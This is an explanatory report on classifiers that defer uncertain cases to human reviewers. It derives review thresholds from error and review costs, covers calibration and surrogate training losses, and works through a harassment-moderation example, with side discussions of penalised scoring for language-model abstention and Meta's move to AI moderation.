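# When a classifier should hand a case to a human: reject-option losses, confidence calibration and changing label definitions

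## How a classifier with human review works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or X-rays into fracture or no fracture. A classifier with human review attaches a confidence to each prediction, acts on the predictions whose confidence is high enough, and sends the remaining cases to a person. Names for this approach include classification with a reject option, selective classification and learning to defer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) described the idea as sixty years old.

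Deferral here means sending a case to a human instead of deciding it automatically. Authors who assume nothing about who decides next call the same act "abstention" or "rejection". *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferral, which it also calls "delegation", from two other ways of pairing a person with a model. In one, the person can look at the model's output and then decides every case. In the other, a formula combines the person's prediction with the model's. Both require a person for every case, whereas deferral doesn't, which makes it appealing when there are more cases than staff can review.

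### One message, from input to decision

Suppose a platform sorts its messages into "harassment" and "not harassment", and a user writes "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting." The classifier computes a raw score for each class, say 1.2 for harassment and −0.4 for not harassment. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Here it gives 0.83 for harassment and 0.17 for not harassment. The larger probability, which belongs to the class the classifier predicts, is called the top-label confidence.

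Suppose the platform has set its review threshold, the top-label confidence below which a case goes to a human, at 0.90. The message's top-label confidence of 0.83 is lower, so it joins the human queue, and a moderator reads it and decides. Another user writes "See you at practice tonight", and the classifier gives that message a probability of 0.04 for harassment and 0.96 for not harassment. The low probability of harassment means high confidence in the other label, so the top-label confidence is 0.96 and the message goes through without a moderator reading it.

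With two classes, the same rule amounts to two cut-offs on the probability of harassment. The system labels a case "not harassment" at 0.10 or below and "harassment" at 0.90 or above, and a person decides the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) also uses two cut-offs but allows them to be at unequal distances from 0.5, which is useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the example that follows, both kinds are equally bad, so one threshold on the top-label confidence is enough.

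### What a day of messages costs

The platform receives 10,000 messages a day. Each wrong decision, either removing a harmless message or leaving harassment up, costs it $20, and each human review costs $2. We assume for now that the reviewer is always right, as Muric and Minton do, although this is generous to reviewers.

Having humans review all 10,000 cases costs 10,000 × $2 = $20,000 a day and produces no errors. If the classifier alone is right 88% of the time, automating every decision produces 1,200 errors a day, which cost 1,200 × $20 = $24,000. If these were the only options, the platform should have humans review everything and stop using the classifier.

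Whether a mixture does better depends on how the confidences are distributed. Muric and Minton ran simulations of 10,000 cases each, drawing the probabilities from a distribution with one hump near 0 and another near 1, because their own system for matching database records had produced scores of that shape. Their balanced version (equal parts of a Beta(2,15) and a Beta(15,2) distribution) suits the example because probabilities distributed this way, if they are accurate, imply a classifier that is right about 88% of the time. Integrating over this distribution gives the cost of a threshold at 0.90. The classifier decides about 4,850 messages and gets about 280 of them wrong, which costs $5,600. The other 5,150 go to reviewers, which costs $10,300. The total is about $15,900, about $4,100 less than reviewing everything.

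The saving comes from where the errors sit. Left to itself, this classifier would make nearly 1,200 of them, and about 900 fall in the half of the traffic that people read. Had the errors been spread evenly over all confidences, deferring half the messages would have caught only half the errors and the bill would have been about $22,000, worse than reviewing everything. (The figure of 0.90 itself follows from the two prices by Chow's rule, which the next section derives.)

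### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how such a system performs at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

| Message | Probability of harassment | Predicted label | Top-label confidence | Correct label | At a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | harassment | 0.99 | harassment | decided, right |
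| 2 | 0.02 | not harassment | 0.98 | not harassment | decided, right |
| 3 | 0.03 | not harassment | 0.97 | not harassment | decided, right |
| 4 | 0.96 | harassment | 0.96 | harassment | decided, right |
| 5 | 0.05 | not harassment | 0.95 | harassment | decided, wrong |
| 6 | 0.92 | harassment | 0.92 | harassment | decided, right |
| 7 | 0.15 | not harassment | 0.85 | not harassment | deferred |
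| 8 | 0.78 | harassment | 0.78 | not harassment | deferred |
| 9 | 0.30 | not harassment | 0.70 | not harassment | deferred |
| 10 | 0.55 | harassment | 0.55 | not harassment | deferred |

The classifier decides six of the ten messages, so coverage is 60%. One of the six decisions is wrong, so selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. Dividing by all ten messages would give 10%, which understates the error rate of the automatic decisions. Messages 8 and 10 don't count as errors because a reviewer replaces the classifier's wrong predictions with the right labels. The classifier also sends messages 7 and 9 to a reviewer, at $2 each, although its predictions for them are right.

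Message 5 might read "Saw your daughter at the bus stop again", which is a threat but contains no abusive words. The classifier labels it harmless with a confidence of 0.95, so a person will review it only if the threshold is above 0.95.

Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk. At 0.96 the classifier decides four messages and gets none wrong. At 0.80 it decides seven and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 14%, and at 0.50 it decides all ten and gets three wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, the standard picture of how a selective classifier performs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states the usual trade-off, which is that more coverage means lower accuracy on the decided cases. The ten messages fit this pattern only roughly. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 raises selective risk from 14% to 17%, because the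 one extra message that goes to review is one the classifier had right. A higher threshold can never increase coverage, but it lowers the error rate only to the extent that errors are concentrated at low confidence.

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f predicts a label for the input x, and the selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system decides and 0 if it defers. Geifman and El-Yaniv define coverage as φ = E[g(x)], where E is the average over all cases. They define selective risk as R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where y is the correct label and ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the same two measures to automated scientific reasoning.

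Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested the top softmax output as a confidence score. Their network classified about 93.5% of validation images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used roughly 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would keep selective risk under 1%, allowing a 0.1% chance of missing that target. With this threshold, the network classified 78.6% of another 5,000 or so images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They targeted an error rate instead of a cost because in many applications nobody can sensibly assign a cost to a mistake. Their example is deciding when a self-driving car should return control to the driver.

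### What it takes for 0.95 to mean 95%

Their procedure uses labelled images to set the threshold, so the confidence score only has to rank the cases, with likely errors at the bottom. A platform that wants to calculate its threshold directly from its prices also needs the score to be an accurate probability. Among cases scored 0.95, the classifier should be right about 95% of the time.

That statement is true if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. People can check this by labeling 1,000 messages with a top-label confidence of 0.95. If the confidence is calibrated, about 950 of the predictions will be right and 50 wrong. Deciding these messages automatically then costs 50 × $20 = $1,000, half the cost of reviewing them. If only 850 are right, the classifier is overconfident and the 150 errors cost $3,000, so the platform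 loses $1,000 by automating messages that it should have sent to people. The scores alone would not reveal the loss, because the classifier outputs 0.95 in either case.

Calibration is defined over groups of cases. Nalisnick and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and call a classifier calibrated with respect to that division if the probability it gives a label equals the label's average frequency within the group. The usual version in machine learning groups cases by their top-label confidence. Accuracy can vary within such a group. The 1,000 messages might consist of 500 in English, on which the classifier is right 99% of the time, and 500 in another language, on which it is right 91% of the time. The average is 95%, so the confidence passes the check, even though the second half contains nine times as many errors as the first. Finer divisions give stronger guarantees. A later section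 covers one of them, top-label calibration, which checks each predicted class separately.

A calibrated classifier may also be unable to separate easy messages from hard ones. Suppose 12% of messages are harassment and a classifier gives every message a 0.88 probability of being "not harassment". It is right 88% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every message. A threshold above 0.88 sends every message to review, which costs $20,000, and a lower threshold sends none, which costs $24,000. The savings computed earlier required confidences that were accurate and also varied enough to separate easy messages from hard ones.

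### Two meanings of "calibration"

The research literature also uses "calibration" in a second sense that has little to do with counting messages. In that sense, it describes the loss, the function that scores a model's mistakes during training and that training is meant to minimize.

A platform wants to minimise a loss that penalises both wrong decisions and human reviews. This loss jumps when a message crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the usual training methods, which improve a model by following slopes, can't use it. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. However, a model could do very well on the surrogate and still defer the wrong cases. Theorists call a surrogate "calibrated" if the model that minimises it exactly also makes the best possible choice between deciding and deferring.

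Either of these two properties can hold without the other, so "calibration" below always refers to probabilities, and "consistency" refers to the property of the loss. A consistent surrogate can lead to the right choices through scores that are not probabilities, and a network trained with a consistent surrogate on limited data can still output 0.95 for predictions that are right 85% of the time. Some papers use "calibration" more broadly. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), for example, uses "coverage-calibration" for choosing the threshold that yields a target coverage, which does not require calibrated probabilities.

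### Where such systems are in use

The main example is content moderation, where Nalisnick and colleagues describe deferral as common practice. A model removes what is obviously prohibited, and people judge the ambiguous rest. Muric and Minton also name medical triage as an application. The arrangement suits data labelling too, where a language model can label most of a dataset and leave the items it is uncertain about to people.

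The human share of moderation work is shrinking quickly. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and deploy more advanced AI systems wherever these consistently beat its current methods. People would remain central to the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta planned for them to replace 90% of them for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says that in its internal tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Employees objected that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts and that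 Meta had too few measures of their performance, which Meta denies. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), staff add that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now have a harder time getting mistakes fixed.

Both accounts could be accurate. Average performance over all content can improve while performance on satire and less common languages gets worse, and Meta's percentages are relative figures from its own tests, given without the underlying error rates. The comparison also implies that human moderators make a fair number of mistakes, so this report will later drop the assumption that the reviewer is always right.

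Anyone who runs such a system has to answer three questions. How does a loss that penalizes abstaining relate to calibrated probabilities? When is the top-label confidence good enough to use for a review threshold? What happens to that threshold when the platform changes a definition, for example by rewriting its harassment rule so that the same message gets a different correct label?

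## Working out the threshold from costs

The review threshold of 0.90 in the messaging example follows from two costs, $20 for a wrong decision and $2 for a review. Only their ratio affects the threshold. Dividing both by $20 gives a cost of 1 for a wrong decision and a review cost, c, of 0.10. The 0-1-c loss assigns 0 to a correct decision, 1 to a wrong one and c to a deferral.

### Chow's rule

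Let p be the true probability of the likeliest class for a given message. The best choice between deciding and deferring takes three lines to derive:

- Deciding costs 1 − p on average, because the likeliest label is wrong with probability 1 − p.
- Deferring costs c, whatever p is.
- So the system should decide when 1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, and with c = 0.10 it gives the threshold of 0.90. "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" has a top-label confidence of 0.83, so its expected error cost is 0.17 × $20 = $3.40, and a $2 review is cheaper. "See you at practice tonight" has a confidence of 0.96 and an expected error cost of $0.80, so reviewing it would cost $1.20 more. The daily cost is the sum of the costs for each message, so taking the cheaper option for each one minimises the total.

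The rule comes from work on reading machines. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a system for recognising printed characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise. It had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and it chose among them by minimising expected risk under weights fixed in advance. Later authors usually credit the rule to a 1970 article by Chow.

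The simulated day of 10,000 messages from the previous section shows what happens when the threshold is set below or above 0.90. The figures come from integrating over the same distribution of probabilities, and costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Review threshold | Decided automatically | Wrong decisions | Selective risk | Reviews | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8,593 | 812 | 9.5% | 1,407 | $19,100 |
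| 0.85 | 7,161 | 565 | 7.9% | 2,839 | $17,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,853 | 280 | 5.8% | 5,147 | $15,900 |
| 0.95 | 1,892 | 59 | 3.1% | 8,108 | $17,400 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 saves about $4,400 by preventing 221 errors, but adds 2,961 reviews, which cost about $5,900. Lowering it to 0.85 saves about $4,600 by avoiding 2,308 reviews, but lets through another 285 errors, which cost $5,700.

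Review can also be too expensive to be worth using. The probabilities of the K classes add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the chance that the most likely label is wrong is at most 1 − 1/K. If c exceeds 1 − 1/K, even a blind guess is cheaper on average than a review, so the optimal system never defers. For two classes the limit is 0.5, so the platform should stop reviewing messages if a review costs more than $10. If it sorted messages into ten categories instead, the limit would be 0.9, or $18.

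Chow's rule applies to the true probability p, but a classifier supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. A later section therefore covers how to check and correct the confidence.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

So far, removing a harmless message has cost the platform as much as leaving harassment up. Suppose instead that missed harassment costs $20, a wrongful removal costs $4 (the user appeals and gets the message back) and a review still costs $2. If P is the probability of harassment, allowing the message costs 20 × P dollars on average and removing it costs 4 × (1 − P).

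| P(harassment) | Top-label confidence | Allow | Remove | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | $1.00 | $3.80 | $2.00 | allow |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | $2.40 | $3.52 | $2.00 | review |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | $6.00 | $2.80 | $2.00 | review |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $12.00 | $1.60 | $2.00 | remove |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | $19.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | remove |

Allowing a message costs no more on average than reviewing it when 20 × P ≤ 2, so the platform should allow it when P is at most 0.10. Removing a message costs no more on average than reviewing it when 4 × (1 − P) ≤ 2, so the platform should remove it when P is at least 0.50. People review the messages in between.

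No single threshold on the top-label confidence can produce this policy. The message at P = 0.12 has a top-label confidence of 0.88 and goes to a person, while the message at P = 0.60 has a confidence of 0.60 and comes down automatically. A threshold high enough to send the first message to a person would send the second one too. On the simulated day, the best single threshold is about 0.83 and costs about $12,400, compared with about $10,300 for the two cut-offs.

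In the row at P = 0.30, the most likely label is "not harassment", but removal is the cheaper automatic action because a 30% risk of a $20 mistake is worse than a 70% risk of a $4 one. Without a reviewer, a system that always acts on the most likely label would therefore make the wrong choice here. The platform should instead remove every message with P above 1/6, the point at which both actions have an expected cost of $3.33. That is also the most it should pay for a review at these prices.

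The general rule is to defer a case when the cheapest automatic action costs more, on average, than a review. In symbols, let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of action a when the correct label is y, and let p(y | x) be the probability of label y given the input x. The cheapest automatic action has the expected cost

r(x) = min over a of Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, a),

where the sum runs over all labels y. The system defers when r(x) is greater than the price of a review. With equal error costs, r(x) is just 1 − p times that cost, and the rule turns back into Chow's.

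The general form is useful when some errors matter less than others. Suppose the platform also grades harassment as mild or severe, and mixing up the two grades costs only $3 because both lead to removal. The classifier gives a message a probability of 0.50 for each grade. That is the lowest top-label confidence possible with two candidates, but an automatic decision costs $1.50 on average, so a $2 review isn't worth it.

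For two classes, *MOBA* (2019) expresses the policy as two rejection thresholds. It credits Tortorella with one method of finding them, which chooses both thresholds together to minimise total cost, given the costs of correct decisions, errors and rejections. Tortorella worked from the ROC curve, which plots the share of harassment a classifier catches against the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connected this method with a generalised form of Chow's rule.

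The costs in this rule apply to actions, whereas a separate line of work assigns costs to errors in the probabilities themselves. In *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, Yang and Bi (2025) penalize underestimating a risk more than overestimating it, and they treat this separately from choosing a cut-off.

### Error caps and full queues

Many organisations never put a price on a review. Management may promise that no more than 5% of automatic decisions will be wrong, or the platform may simply employ a certain number of reviewers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, analysed three versions of the problem:

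| Version | What the organisation fixes | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | the price of a deferral | lowest total cost of errors and deferrals |
| Bounded improvement | a cap on selective risk | highest coverage |
| Bounded abstention | a minimum coverage | lowest selective risk |

They proved that the same form of rule is optimal for all three. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost. The system decides the case if that cost is below a threshold and defers it if the cost is above. At exactly the threshold, it decides with a fixed probability.

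The best policy decides the most confident cases first and only has to choose where to stop. Suppose a system instead automatically decides a message with a top-label confidence of 0.85 and defers another with a confidence of 0.92. Swapping them keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.07, so any policy that leaves such a swap open can be improved. In 1957, Chow had already considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, as an alternative to setting weights.

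The random choice at the threshold matters only when many cases share a score. If 1,000 messages score exactly 0.80 and reviewers have time for 400, the platform can pick the 400 at random.

#### A 5% error cap is not a 0.95 threshold

A cap on selective risk limits the average error over all decided messages, so the threshold can be lower than one minus the cap. If at most 5% of decisions may be wrong, a threshold of 0.95 is too strict, because most decided messages are safer than those at the threshold. On the simulated day, a threshold of 0.95 gives a selective risk of 3.1%, and the system decides only 1,892 messages. Lowering the threshold to about 0.916 raises the selective risk to 5%, and the system decides about 3,960 messages, twice as many.

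Franc and colleagues write the cut-off on expected cost as b + λ, where λ is the cap and b is the extra risk the last admitted case can have because the earlier ones fall below the average. In the example, λ is 0.05 and b is about 0.034, so the system decides messages whose error probability is at most 0.084. Computing b exactly requires the full distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody has. In practice people tune the cut-off on labelled data, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with photographs.

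The last message automated under the 5% cap has an expected error cost of 0.084 × $20, or about $1.70, so the cap produces the same decisions as a review price of $1.70. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, give the explicit relation between a risk cap and a review price. A platform that pays $2 for a review and caps selective risk at 5% therefore reviews some messages whose expected error cost is less than $2.

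The cap and the prices give the same threshold for only one mix of messages. If more messages start to score just above 0.90, selective risk at that threshold rises. A platform with a 5% cap then has to raise its threshold and find more reviewers. If it sets the threshold from prices instead, it stays at 0.90 and accepts the extra errors, because reviewing these messages would still cost more than it saves.

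#### What one more review is worth

Suppose the platform employs seven reviewers who each read about 200 messages a day. They can handle roughly 1,400 of the 5,147 messages that Chow's rule would send them. It is best for them to start with the messages the classifier is least confident about, which lowers the review threshold to 0.80.

The next message in line has a 0.20 chance of being misclassified, so reviewing it would save 0.20 × $20 = $4 on average. Economists call this the shadow price of a review, the amount the platform would gain from one more review before paying for it. Since a review costs $2, the net gain is $2. The platform should keep adding reviewers until the threshold is back at 0.90, where the next review saves exactly what it costs. Doing so would save about $3,200 a day.

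The shadow price changes with the traffic even if the costs stay fixed. If the number of messages doubles to 20,000 with the same staff, people can read only 7% of them. The threshold drops to about 0.76 and the next review is worth about $4.90. With a fixed threshold, the queue would keep growing, so a platform with a hard limit on reviews should rank messages and let the threshold move.

Muric and Minton derive the same ordering for two classes. If P is the probability of harassment, a review prevents an expected min(P, 1 − P) errors. This is greatest at P = 0.5, so a fixed budget should go to the messages closest to 0.5. That holds for overall accuracy, but their main formula maximises only the number of correctly identified positives. Taken literally, their formula would let a platform reach the maximum without any reviewers by removing every message, because it contains no penalty for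 wrongful removals. The objective for a review budget should count both missed harassment and wrongful removals.

They also show that the ordering changes if the platform measures its performance by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of removed messages that really were harassment) with recall (the share of harassment that it removed). For calibrated probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. If the best achievable score is 0.80, the cut-off between allowing and removing is 0.40, and the messages most worth reviewing are no longer those with probabilities around 0.5. The case-by-case derivation of Chow's rule does not apply here because F1 is a ratio of totals, so the value of correcting one message depends on the outcomes for all the others.

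#### The error costs don't go away

With a cap or a quota, an organisation doesn't have to set a cost for a review, but it still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In *MOBA*, the cost-based model needs every cost, while bounded abstention still needs the costs of the two errors. If those are equal, bounded abstention minimises the plain error rate.

Treating both kinds of error as equally bad is a substantial assumption in medicine. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for a range of risk scores in which a prostate cancer test should give no verdict. It fixes the share of patients who must get a verdict and minimises the error rate among them. Under a symmetry condition on the scores, the best range is centred on the score at which the probability of cancer is 1/2. That centre depends on counting a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.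 If a missed cancer were five times as bad as a false alarm, the two verdicts would have equal expected harm at a cancer probability of 1/6, and the range without a verdict would have to move down towards the corresponding score.

### The same loss as an exam for language models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a way of grading language models that is the 0-1-c loss on a different scale. They argue that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but never lower it.

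They propose adding a confidence target t to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At p = t, answering and abstaining are equally good.

Subtracting this score from 1 and multiplying the result by 1 − t turns it into a loss. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of (1 + t/(1 − t)) × (1 − t) = 1, and "I don't know" has a loss of 1 − t. This is the 0-1-c loss with c = 1 − t, so Chow's threshold of 1 − c is t. The best option stays the same because subtracting from 1 gives the highest score the lowest loss, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order.

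The messaging platform's costs match the exam's scoring with t = 0.9. Compared with paying for a review, a correct automatic decision saves $2 and a wrong one loses $18. Dividing by $2 turns these into +1 and −9, the same scores as in the formula.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer when confidence is above | Equivalent review cost c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
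| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. By its own formula the penalty should be 3, and 2 belongs to t = 2/3.)

The first row is ordinary benchmark grading. Abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so c is 1. This is above the limit of 1 − 1/K for any number of classes, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove this directly for any test that scores answers 0 or 1 and abstentions 0. Some exams for people penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

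Researchers disagree about whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want it in the instructions so that one model can adapt to every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often does best under a low penalty and one that abstains more often does best under a high penalty, and no model that makes mistakes is best under all penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) puts the penalty in the prompt and asks the model for a numerical confidence along with its answer, so that the two can be compared. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also states the penalty, in tests of 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. Its harshest version deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence.

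*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does the opposite. It tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, and applies a penalty of 4 without telling them, to measure how readily each product abstains as sold. The test is fair for a buyer who loses four times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer. A buyer with a different ratio could reasonably rank the products differently.

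### Where the prices come from

Putting a dollar figure on a wrong decision is harder than calculating the threshold. The cost of a review can be based on the reviewer's wage, but the $20 for a wrong decision has to represent a user driven off the platform or a threat left online. One reason Franc and colleagues give for avoiding a review cost altogether is that an organisation may measure errors and reviews in different units, with no way to convert between them. Kalai and colleagues say that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They propose stating a threshold openly instead, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. That works for a benchmark, which is meant to compare models on equal terms, but a platform that picks an arbitrary threshold makes more errors or spends more on wages than it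 needs to.

Missing a death threat also costs more than missing an insult. If missing a credible threat costs $200, a $2 review is worthwhile once the chance of one reaches 1%, compared with 10% when a miss costs $20. The general rule can handle this difference if the classifier has a separate class for threats. If its only classes are "harassment" and "not harassment", the platform has to use an average cost, so it reviews too many possible insults and too few possible threats.

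The price of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Reviewers on a fixed salary cost almost nothing extra per message while they are idle. Once the queue is full, each message they read displaces another, so the relevant price is the $4 shadow price, not the $2 wage cost. The price should also include the cost of delay if a message stays hidden, or stays up, while it waits, and the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, which a later section adds.

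Suppose an error costs $20 but the platform estimates $40. It computes c = 0.05, sets the threshold at 0.95 and pays $17,400 a day, 9% more than necessary. If it estimates $10, it computes c = 0.20, sets the threshold at 0.80 and pays $19,100, 20% more than necessary. For this distribution of messages, estimating half the true cost wastes about twice as much money as estimating double. With either estimate, the platform still spends less than the $20,000 it would cost to review everything.

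An organisation that can't agree on the cost of a wrong decision can calculate the cost implied by its current threshold. If a review costs $2, a threshold of 0.99 makes sense only if a wrong decision costs $2 / 0.01 = $200, and a threshold of 0.70 only if it costs about $6.70. Staff who couldn't come up with a figure themselves may easily recognise that one of these is far too high or too low.

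## Choosing a training loss

The costs give the platform a threshold of 0.90, but it still needs a classifier whose confidences are reliable enough to compare with that threshold. Training one on the 0-1-c loss doesn't work, even though that loss measures what the platform pays.

### Why training needs a substitute

As the first section explained, the 0-1-c loss is flat except where it jumps at the threshold, so training has no slope to follow. If "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" really is harassment, raising the model's confidence in that label from 0.83 to 0.84 is an improvement, but the system still defers the case and the loss is still 0.10. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that searching for the best weights (the numbers inside the model) without slopes is computationally infeasible even for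 the plain error rate.

Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, and the least they should ask of it is consistency, meaning that its exact minimiser follows Chow's rule. (The "calibration" in the title of Ni and colleagues' paper means this property.) Theorists usually prove consistency with an inequality. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, Ni and colleagues proved that

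½ × (excess 0-1-c loss)² ≤ excess cross-entropy,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value. If the right side shrinks to zero, so does the left.

The guarantee is weak unless the cross-entropy is very close to its minimum. To keep the platform's bill within $0.20 a message of the lowest possible, the excess 0-1-c loss must be at most 0.01, and the inequality guarantees this only if the cross-entropy is within 0.00005 of its minimum. If the cross-entropy is within 0.005, the platform could still overspend by $2 a message, which is the price of a review. Consistency is useful for ruling out losses that would lead to the wrong decisions even with unlimited data, but it is little help in predicting how a particular trained network will perform.

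Developers can get a consistent surrogate either by training an ordinary classifier and comparing its confidence with the threshold afterwards, or by building c into the loss.

### Thresholding an ordinary classifier

With two classes, the classifier needs only one score f, positive for "harassment" and negative for "not harassment". Let y be +1 for harassment and −1 otherwise. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Among messages whose true probability of harassment is p, its average is

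p · log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^f).

The derivative with respect to f is ((1 − p)e^f − p) / (1 + e^f). It is zero when e^f = p/(1 − p), so the best score is

f = log(p/(1 − p)).

Under Chow's rule, the system labels a message "harassment" when p is at least 1 − c, or equivalently when f ≥ log((1 − c)/c). At c = 0.10, this threshold is log 9, or about 2.20. By symmetry, the system labels a message "not harassment" when f is −2.20 or lower, and people review everything in between. The message with a confidence of 0.83 had raw scores of 1.2 and −0.4. Their difference, 1.6, serves as f and is between the two thresholds, so the message goes to a person. "See you at practice tonight" has an f of about −3.18, so the system labels it "not harassment".

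Other losses put the same information on a different scale. Ni and colleagues list the threshold for each:

| Loss | Formula, with z = yf | Best score | Threshold | At c = 0.10 | At c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | log((1 − c)/c) | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | ½ log((1 − c)/c) | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2c | 0.80 | 0.60 |

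If the price of a review rises to $4, c becomes 0.20 and the logistic threshold falls to 1.39, so the message that scored 1.6 no longer needs a reviewer. The platform can change the threshold without retraining the classifier, because the logistic loss doesn't depend on c and the best scores are therefore the same at every price. This is useful when the effective price changes as much as it did in the last section, where a full queue doubled it to $4 and twice the traffic raised it to $4.90.

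With more than two classes, the classifier produces one score per class, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the system compares the largest probability with 1 − c. This works because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning one that the true probabilities minimise. Ni and colleagues proved consistency for cross-entropy and for the one-versus-all approach, which trains a separate two-class classifier for each class. The one-versus-all probabilities need not add up to 1, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the approach's weaker results.

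All of this applies to the exact minimiser of the loss. A real network learns from limited data, and any error in its probabilities shifts the effective threshold by the same amount.

### Building the review cost into the loss

Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability. At c = 0.10, the system treats a message with a 92% chance of being harassment the same as one with a 99% chance, so a model only has to learn whether each message is above or below 0.90. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) argue in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* that losses which estimate probabilities do much more than the problem requires, and that piecewise linear losses can be expected to succeed more often because they do only what is required.

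#### Hinge losses

Support vector machines use the ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). For two classes, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) added a second bend to this loss. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the resulting double hinge loss as having one flat piece and two sloping ones, with the ratio of the two slopes depending on the penalty for abstaining.

To find the right ratio of slopes, let the loss be flat above z = 1, fall with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and fall with a steeper slope s below 0. Raising a message's score from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 1 if the message is harassment and raises it by s if it isn't, so the change lowers the expected loss when p > s(1 − p). With s = (1 − c)/c = 9, this condition becomes p > 0.90. The best score is therefore 1 when p is above 0.90, −1 when p is below 0.10, and 0 in between, and any threshold between 0 and 1 reproduces Chow's rule.

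These scores are not probabilities, since messages with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.999 both score 1. If the price of a review changes, so does the slope of the loss, and the platform has to retrain the classifier. The developer is also free to choose the threshold, but real scores don't fall exactly at −1, 0 and 1, and Ni and colleagues write that the loss's empirical performance depends heavily on that choice.

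Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the approach to many classes, mainly for c = ½, where the optimal system decides only if one class has a majority. They analysed two existing losses:

- The Crammer–Singer loss is zero only when the correct class outscores every other by at least 1. The system decides when the top score leads the runner-up by more than a set margin.
- The one-versus-all hinge loss adds up a hinge loss for each class. The system decides when the top score exceeds a cut-off.

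Neither loss is consistent for ordinary classification with more than two classes, because both can fail to identify the most likely class when no class has a majority. Both become consistent when deferral is allowed, because the cases without a majority class are exactly the ones that should go to a person.

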